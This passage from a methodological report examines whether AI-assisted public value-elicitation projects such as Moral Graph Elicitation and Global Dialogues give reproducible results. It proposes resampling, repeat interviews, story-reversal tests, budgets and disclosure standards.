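Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the graph is coherent, with only one small loop. (In a loop, B is wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C.) But a sparse graph would have few loops even if its arrows were random. A hundred arrows drawn at random among 85 cards would form about one loop of three or four cards on average, or about three if every arrow stayed within one scenario. GPT-4 may also have made the graph coherent. If its stories followed a consistent ranking of values by wisdom, and participants approved most of the stories, the graph would have few loops whatever the participants thought.

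### Resampling participants and splitting them in half

The organisers can find the fragile edges using the votes they already have. Software draws 500 participants at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and rebuilds the graph from their votes. It does this 1,000 times and counts how often each edge appears and how often each winning card still wins. An edge with 13 of 20 votes will be missing from roughly 12% of the rebuilt graphs, while one with 17 of 20 will almost always appear. The software has to keep each person's three votes together, because a generous reader may approve all three stories.

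Splitting the participants in half shows how well two smaller versions of the project agree. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), researchers split their human respondents at random 1,000 times and compared how the two halves ranked survey questions. When they ranked the questions by how much answers differed with people's ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35. The full sample is less noisy than either half, so the researchers applied the Spearman–Brown formula for a doubled sample:

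2 × 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.35) ≈ 0.52

Even the full sample's ranking was therefore only moderately repeatable. A value project can compare PageRank scores in the same way, but the correction will be rougher. With 10 voters instead of 20, an edge with 65% support fails 25% of the time instead of 12%, so whole chains of cards can break when the sample is split in half.

Two moral graphs should be compared edge by edge, because they could have 70 edges each and few in common. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of 40 language models that graded text. About six models did worse than a chance benchmark on each random half of the test items, but the halves hardly agreed on which six (a kappa of 0.02).

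Resampling or splitting the votes doesn't test the steps before the vote, because all participants drew on the same pool of cards and the same stories. The organisers can test those steps too by dividing 500 people into two groups of 250 at the start and giving each group its own pool, stories and votes. Judges then match the cards across the two graphs, using the same kind of rule as for repeat interviews. Each graph will be less precise than one built from all 500 people, but the comparison covers the whole process.

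### Asking new people

A new sample from the same population can either vote on the original stories or go through the whole process. Voting on the original stories isolates the effect of who votes. Going through the whole process also changes the cards, and some rare ones will be missing just by luck. If one person in 500 would express a certain value, the chance that nobody in a new sample of 500 expresses it is

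(1 − 1/500)^500 ≈ 0.37

The loss of a few rare cards is therefore normal, whereas a different set of winners would be a serious problem.

Simulated participants would be much cheaper, but they may make the result look more stable than it is. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), AI agents replayed human groups' discussions of a problem and reached full agreement more often than the people had. A task with a correct answer differs from a vote about wisdom, but simulated voters could also agree more often than real ones.

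### Changing who writes the stories, and which way they go

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories and that nobody knows how much a convincing story can sway voters. They suggest that real accounts from users' chats might eventually replace the generated ones.

Until then, a second model can write its own story for each pair of cards, and the software can randomly choose which version each participant reads. If 70% of participants approve of the change in one version and 50% in the other, the edge depends on which model wrote the story. Similar approval rates would be less informative, since the two models may share a bias.

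Reversing the story is a better way to detect a bias that all models share. GPT-4's narrator moves from discipline to curiosity. In a reversed version, someone might read eagerly about astronomy for years without finishing anything, then build a telescope by working on it every evening. Half the participants read each version. Here are two possible results:

| Share who say the narrator became wiser | Discipline to curiosity | Curiosity to discipline |
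|---|---|---|
| Voters think curiosity is wiser | 70% | 20% |
| Voters like stories of personal growth | 70% | 65% |

In the second case, either story would create an edge under a majority rule, so the winning value would depend on which direction the model chose. With 100 readers per story, the five-point difference has a 95% interval from about −8 to 18 points, which would not be good evidence that people prefer curiosity. Both stories also have to be equally well written, because otherwise readers may favor one just for its writing.

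### What the 89% fairness figure shows

The 2024 paper describes its main result about acceptance of the graph in three ways. The abstract says that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair. An appendix says that 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winner ahead of their own. In the fullest account, participants saw their own card with two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, and 89% agreed that their card had ended up in a fair position. The appendix refers to this account, so all three descriptions are probably about the same question.

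If so, the figure supports less than the abstract and the appendix suggest. People can accept that they lost a fair vote without thinking the winner is wiser. Participants also saw only three of the 85 cards, so they could not judge the graph as a whole.

The figure also doesn't show that a second run would put the card in the same position. Someone who likes all three cards may consider any order fair. To find out, the organisers could swap the neighbours for a random half of participants, so that the "wiser" card appears as the less wise one, and explain the swap immediately afterwards. If 85% still called the position fair, the original 89% would be weak evidence that people agreed with the order, but if only 40% did, it would be good evidence. A high figure for both orders would still be useful to the organisers, because it would suggest that participants would have accepted a different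 result.

### Groups that considered the same question twice

No one appears to have published a second moral graph for the same three scenarios. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph with 100 scenarios and participants from around the world. Klingefjord's final note about a related project, posted on the research funding site Manifund, contains no results.

Klingefjord and colleagues reran the question from *Collective Constitutional AI*, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", with 300 new Americans and 25 of the original starting statements. Another 300 people considered the abortion message on the same platform. The rerun could have shown whether a new group would support the same principles as the original 1,002 people, but the 2024 paper compares the processes only on how participants rated them. Comparing support for the 25 shared statements in the two sets of voting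 records would replicate at least that part of the process.

Citizens' juries provide better evidence. Tully and colleagues ran two juries in Greater Manchester with the same witnesses and programme but different jurors. After the hearings, the jurors said who should have access to patient records.

| Who would use the records | Jury 1: yes, out of 17 | Jury 2: yes, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Health service staff deciding which services to fund | 15 | 17 |
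| Health service staff researching prescribing | 15 | 17 |
| University staff researching prescribing | 15 | 14 |
| Local authorities planning care homes | 10 | 6 |
| A company comparing deaths after surgery | 10 | 6 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 3 | 1 |
| A drug company considering new research | 12 | 10 |

The majorities differed on two of the seven uses, by 10 votes to 6 each time. If both juries came from a population with the same views, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time, so two small panels can reach opposite decisions by chance alone.

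Discussion can push juries further apart. Before the hearings, four people in the first jury and six in the second wanted local authorities to have access. Afterwards, support had risen to ten in the first jury and was still six in the second. One persuasive speaker can change several votes, so 17 jurors provide less independent evidence than 17 people who vote alone. Value interviews keep participants apart so they can't sway each other, but everyone talks to the same chatbot, which could sway them all in the same direction.

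*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on a later pair of juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry following the same five-day programme. Jurors chose between an accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions, a less accurate one that could, and a compromise. The two juries voted similarly on stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants and criminal justice. On job recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the compromise.

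For a single comparison, chance would produce such a large difference in support for the compromise only about 2% of the time. Such a result is less surprising across four scenarios, and the two cities may also differ. Still, organisers who had held only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear preference that the Manchester jury did not share.

### Whether AI summaries of public input are reproducible

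When a language model summarises the public's views, it can change the group result even if no participant changes their answer. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on opinions about ten subjects, including tariffs and tipping. Each model summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions three times. Another model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored the summaries from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the sets grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

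These scores don't show whether the three summaries made the same points, because two summaries can score equally well while leaving out different concerns. The study does provide good evidence that the models share an error. In a further test with 1,000 opinions on each of two subjects, all the models represented people who believed they held a minority view less well than everyone else. On tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 between randomly chosen groups. A new summary from the same model, or from another of these models, would probably underrepresent the same people.

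Rerunning one model also makes the results look more stable than switching to a different model would. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Gemma 4 rated the quality of 391 group discussions three times. The agreement among its three sets of ratings was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, while its agreement with Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.79.

Studies of other tasks show that even identical inputs may not produce identical results. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial versions of leading models with 70 prompts, sent five times on each of two days, and the models did not reproduce their assessments. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that repeated data analyses could differ even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. A moral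 graph relies on a model to label contexts, write stories and merge cards. The organisers cannot count on generating the same material again, so they need to store what participants saw.

Researchers could test whether a summary is repeatable by borrowing the design of *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026), in which small models write 100 summaries of each document. They would summarize the same public input 100 times, list the points in each summary, and count how often each point appears. If a concern appears in only 55 of the 100, a policymaker who reads one summary has about a 55% chance of seeing it.

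## Choosing the checks, acting on them and reporting them

Organisers usually report how participants felt about a value project but seldom whether running it again would give the same results, even though some of the checks for this cost almost nothing.

### What existing projects report

Two recent projects use similar methods on a larger scale. The AI company Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, for 10 to 15 minutes each. It then invited all Claude users to a similar conversation about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part in one week. The other project is Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI. The organisation's *Global Dialogues* describes online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes with people around the world.

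In the table, "none reported" refers to the organisers' main public account of the project, and "not checked" marks points the audit left open.

| Process | Repeat interview | Wording test | Repeated extraction | Edit log | Replication of the group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | None reported | None reported | None reported | One full conversation, but no count of edits | None reported |
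| Collective Constitutional AI | Not checked | Not checked | Does not apply, since people wrote their own statements | Not checked | Another team reran the question but compared only participants' ratings |
| Habermas Machine | Not checked | Not checked | Does not apply to individuals, who write their own opinions | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | None reported | None reported | Partial: two automated methods compared | None; participants did not review the final proposals | None reported |
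| Anthropic, 1,250 professionals | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, 80,508 Claude users | One round only; a study over time announced | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Global Dialogues | Panels planned for 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Partial: one question repeated in three rounds |

The table contains no repeat interview. *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, by Inel, Draws and Aroyo, describes data collection for AI as typically a one-off exercise. Anthropic lists the lack of follow-up among its study's limitations, and its privacy terms now allow it to analyse one person's answers from several studies together. Such analysis could show how people's views develop, but it would not be a retest if the studies ask different questions.

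Global Dialogues comes closest to replicating a group result. In each of three rounds between March and August 2025, participants tended to think that AI would make better decisions for them than their government representatives. Agreement rose slightly each round, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. This is good evidence that the group figure is steady, but it doesn't show whether the same person would answer the same way twice. The result also comes from a fixed question, which is easier to repeat than a conversation.

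Two automated methods can agree and still miss the same thing. OpenAI tried two automated ways of turning people's rankings into proposed changes to its Model Spec. One gave a model large batches of conversations and the other gave it one at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially. But a researcher who read the responses inferred that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach had missed.

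OpenAI also had a model rank the responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Some of the remaining 20% may be due to people answering inconsistently. When people judge the same contested kidney pair twice, their answers match between 76% and 86% of the time. If OpenAI had asked some participants to rank the same responses again, it could have estimated how much of the disagreement was with the Spec rather than inconsistency.

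### Planning the checks for 500 people

The median participant in Moral Graph Elicitation took 15 minutes, so 500 people need about 125 hours. At $12 an hour, the rate that Keswani and colleagues paid, those hours cost $1,500 before platform fees. The next table lists the checks in the order a team with little money should run them. The times in the table are estimates, except the 15 minutes for a full session.

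| Check | People | Extra minutes each | Extra hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the extraction, merging and vote count on stored data | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reword the opening message for a random half | 250 of the 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a random half to write what matters to them before the chat | 250 of the 500 | 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Show a random fifth a decoy card | 100 of the 500 | 1 | 1.7 | 10 |
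| Repeat the interview after two weeks | 100 called back | 18 | 30 | 40 |
| Repeat it with a different chatbot | Another 100 called back | 18 | 30 | 70 |
| Collect new votes on the 20 least certain edges | 200 new people | 15 | 50 | 120 |
| Run the whole process again | 500 new people | 15 | 125 | 245 |

The first five checks add 40 hours, or $480, which is about a third of the cost of the original interviews. Everything in the table would cost $2,940 and nearly triple the participant hours.

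Repeated extraction comes first because extraction errors also affect the later checks. If two runs on the same transcript agree only 70% of the time, a repeat interview is unlikely to do better, and the team should improve the prompt before paying anyone to return. A full session in the original trial used about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Even if every run used that many, running 100 transcripts ten times each would take 35 million tokens, twice as many as the trial's 500 sessions. A team can practise on Anthropic's 1,250 published transcripts before its own interviews begin. The Global Dialogues data are also open, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* notes, so outsiders can resample those results without recruiting anyone.

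The next three checks are cheap only if the team builds them into the original interviews. They also use up ordinary interviews faster than one might expect. If the software assigns each of them independently, the number of people who get the original message, no writing task and no decoy is

500 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 100

That is too few to call back, because some won't return. The team can instead call back people from the 400 who saw no decoy, and give each of them the same message and the same writing task, if any, as before.

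One group of 100 people repeats the standard interview, as a baseline for a second group of 100 who repeat it with a changed chatbot. With groups of this size, the team could detect only a large fall in agreement, of about 20 points, when the chatbot changes. Filling both groups requires 300 invitations if two thirds of people return. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 79% of the people who had completed three sessions completed a fourth, but only 42% of those completed a fifth. At the lower rate, 300 invitations would bring back about 125 people, enough for only one group.

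New people are most useful for the edges that resampling has shown to be fragile. If 200 people each read ten stories, they produce 2,000 votes, or 100 for each of 20 edges. With 100 voters instead of 20, an edge with 65% true support would rarely fail by chance. The same votes could instead cover ten edges, with 100 votes on a story in each direction, which is better if the team suspects that the stories are persuading people.

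A full second run comes last because it is expensive and doesn't show which step caused a difference. Splitting the original 500 participants into two separate groups from the start gives a rougher version of the same check without taking more of participants' time.

The team also has to pay judges. Comparing 100 pairs of cards from the same person and 100 from strangers takes two judges about 13 hours in total, at two minutes a pair. Sorting ten cards from each of 100 transcripts takes them about another 17 hours, at five minutes a transcript.

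These costs hardly grow with the size of the project. Interviewing 320 people again would estimate a match rate to within about five percentage points, whether the project had interviewed 500 people or 80,000. For Anthropic's larger study, that would have meant repeating 0.4% of the interviews. A company that can run that many interviews has little financial reason to skip a retest.

### What to do with unstable answers

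A callback of 100 people shows how often cards change, but not which of the other 400 people would have changed theirs. If the team wants to treat people differently when their cards change, it has to interview everyone twice, which takes another 125 hours. Otherwise it can only report the rate of change and allow for it in the group result.

If everyone does have two cards, the team can choose among six treatments.

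| Treatment | When it works best | Effect on representation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The person usually gives one answer and departed from it once | Favours people with time for a third interview |
| Weight by consistency | The team wants to know what settled people think | People who find the question hard count for less |
| Use the latest answer | The person has learned something | Everyone counts once, but people who did not return keep an older answer |
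| Show the person both answers | The person can explain the difference | Everyone has a say, but some may give up a sincere concern to look consistent |
| Record "undecided" | The person is torn | The person stays visible if the published total includes them |
| Drop the person | The person was not paying attention | People who find the question hard disappear along with careless ones |

Inconsistency is a poor sign of carelessness. After Keswani and colleagues excluded 183 of their 1,410 participants (13%) for failing attention checks, the remaining participants' answers were still less stable when they found the choice difficult, weighed more facts or took longer to respond. Removing inconsistent people makes the remaining data look better, but it will tend to remove people who deliberate.

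This can change the result. Suppose 300 parents find the homework question easy and 60% of them choose discipline, while 200 find it hard and 30% of them choose discipline. The overall share is

(300 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.30) ÷ 500 = 48%

Now suppose that 10% of the first group and 40% of the second get a different card at the second interview, and the team drops them. That leaves 270 and 120 people. If each group is still split as before, discipline's share becomes

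(270 × 0.60 + 120 × 0.30) ÷ 390 ≈ 51%

Discipline now has a majority, although nobody values it more than before. Giving inconsistent people half weight would move its share about half as far, to 49%.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2025) describes an open tool that measures how far a sample differs from a population. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares. In the homework example, people who find the question hard fall from 40% to 31% of the sample, so the distance is about nine points. The index covers demographic groups, but a sample can keep its balance of ages and countries while losing the people who find a question hard. Organisers should therefore ask everyone how hard the question was and calculate the distance for those answers as well.

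Asking a third time helps some people much more than others. If a person chooses between two values and picks one of them 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will be that value about 95% of the time:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95

Someone who picks an answer 55% of the time will pick it in at least two of three interviews only 57% of the time. A third interview can correct an occasional departure from a person's usual answer, but it can't produce a reliable answer from someone who is undecided.

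Some of the instability comes from recording only one value per person. Anthropic sorted each person's hopes for AI into one main category but allowed several categories for their concerns, because people tended to express several distinct worries. Many participants began by talking about productivity and mentioned something else, such as time with their family, only when the interviewer asked why productivity mattered to them. If only one category is allowed, such a person could be counted under "professional excellence" in one interview and "time freedom" in another. Allowing several categories might let both interviews record both values.

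The fairest default is to keep everyone who passed the attention checks and give each of their two cards half a vote, so that each person has the same total weight. In the homework example, this keeps discipline at 48%. The team can also show people both cards, unlabelled, and let them choose one, both, neither or "undecided". It should count the undecided in the published total. If 48% choose discipline, 32% choose curiosity and 20% are undecided, leaving out the undecided would raise discipline to 60%, and a developer would not see that a fifth of people were undecided.

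### How much reliability each use needs

The evidence a team needs depends on what it will do with the result. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed rule is right. Adopting the rule has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of adopting a wrong rule ÷ (cost of adopting a wrong rule + cost of missing a right one)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 80% if adopting a wrong rule is four times as bad as the other mistake, and to 95% if it is 19 times as bad.

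A rough map of concerns can tolerate a lot of error, because a mistake usually means someone looks into the wrong subject first. In Anthropic's larger study, the two most common hopes were professional excellence (18.8%) and personal transformation (13.7%). If those were the true shares and a classifier had assigned a fifth of all interviews to the nine categories at random, the measured shares would be about 17.3% and 13.2%, in the same order.

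Close rankings are much less reliable, even with 80,508 people. Financial independence had 9.7% and societal transformation 9.4%, a gap of about 240 people. Moving 120 interviews from the first category to the second would close it. So the data can be good enough to list what people hope for but too uncertain to rank two hopes this close together.

Comparisons between countries need more care because the chatbot interviewed people in 70 languages. Anthropic found that concern about losing meaning was more common in East Asia than elsewhere. This may be a real difference, but language varies with region, so differences in wording could also contribute. The team could separate the two effects by randomly assigning bilingual participants to one of their languages.

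A rule for training a model needs the strongest evidence, because the model may repeat a mistake in a very large number of conversations. OpenAI sets no numbers, but it is similarly less likely to adopt public proposals that affect the higher levels of its Model Spec, and it wants more deliberation and expert input before more consequential changes. No organisation in the audit appears to publish a numerical pass mark, so the following are starting points.

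| Use | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Map of concerns | The main categories stay the same after repeated extraction and a reworded question; individual cards may change often |
| Comparison of groups | Similar reliability in every group and language |
| Clarification of an existing guideline | The same value wins in about 80% of resamples, and participants confirm the final wording |
| Rule for training a model | The same value wins in about 95% of resamples, and also with a reworded message, another chatbot, reversed stories and new participants |
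| Personal settings for one user | That user's own answers agree over time, and the user can change the setting |

If the chatbot slants every card, the slant will be in every resample, so a value that wins in 95% of resamples does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being right. For a training rule, the tests of wording, chatbot and stories therefore matter more than the exact percentage. The last row differs from the others because a steady average across a crowd does not help a user whose own card is wrong.

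One objection to strict thresholds is that they favour the developer. If a public proposal fails a check, the existing rule stays, even though the company may never have tested whether its own staff would write the same rule twice. This is a serious problem when the existing rule has little support. Organisers can reduce it by treating a failed check as a reason to collect more evidence, not as support for the existing rule. They can also hold both rules to the same standard by asking new participants to choose between them without telling them which is in force.

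Participants should review a proposal even if it passes the checks. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do this and may have misinterpreted what people meant. The 200 people who return for a second interview could read the proposed rule and judge whether it expresses their view. At one minute each, this would add about three hours in total.

### What to disclose

Small omissions can make a result hard to interpret. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* counts six dialogues and over 10,000 participants in 2025, while the Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000 participants, and neither explains the difference. The first also reports that 58% of participants agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The second reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. The two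 descriptions probably refer to the same question, but someone can expect good decisions from a system without trusting it.

A report on a value project should include:

- the number of people invited, interviewed, excluded and called back in each round, with the reasons for exclusions
- the exact wording of every scenario and question, in every language
- the dates of the interviews, and the exact version and instructions of each model that interviewed people, wrote or merged cards, wrote stories or judged matches
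- the match rate between repeat interviews, with the interval, the matching rule, the rate for strangers and the margin of error
- the results of the wording, chatbot and extraction tests, and a list of the checks the team did not run
- the number of drafts that people changed or objected to, and the share who approved a decoy
- the treatment of unstable answers, and the group result under at least one other treatment
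- how often each winning value still wins after resampling
- the uses for which the organisers consider the result reliable enough
- the date by which they will gather the values again

For a rule that guides a model, that date should be no more than two years away. The organisers should bring it forward if the model starts handling a new kind of request, or if a major event changes how people see the subject. They can detect changes in opinion early by repeating a few benchmark questions, as Global Dialogues does in each round. With 1,000 people in each of two rounds, a change of more than about four and a half percentage points is unlikely to be due to sampling alone, and would justify repeating the full interviews early.
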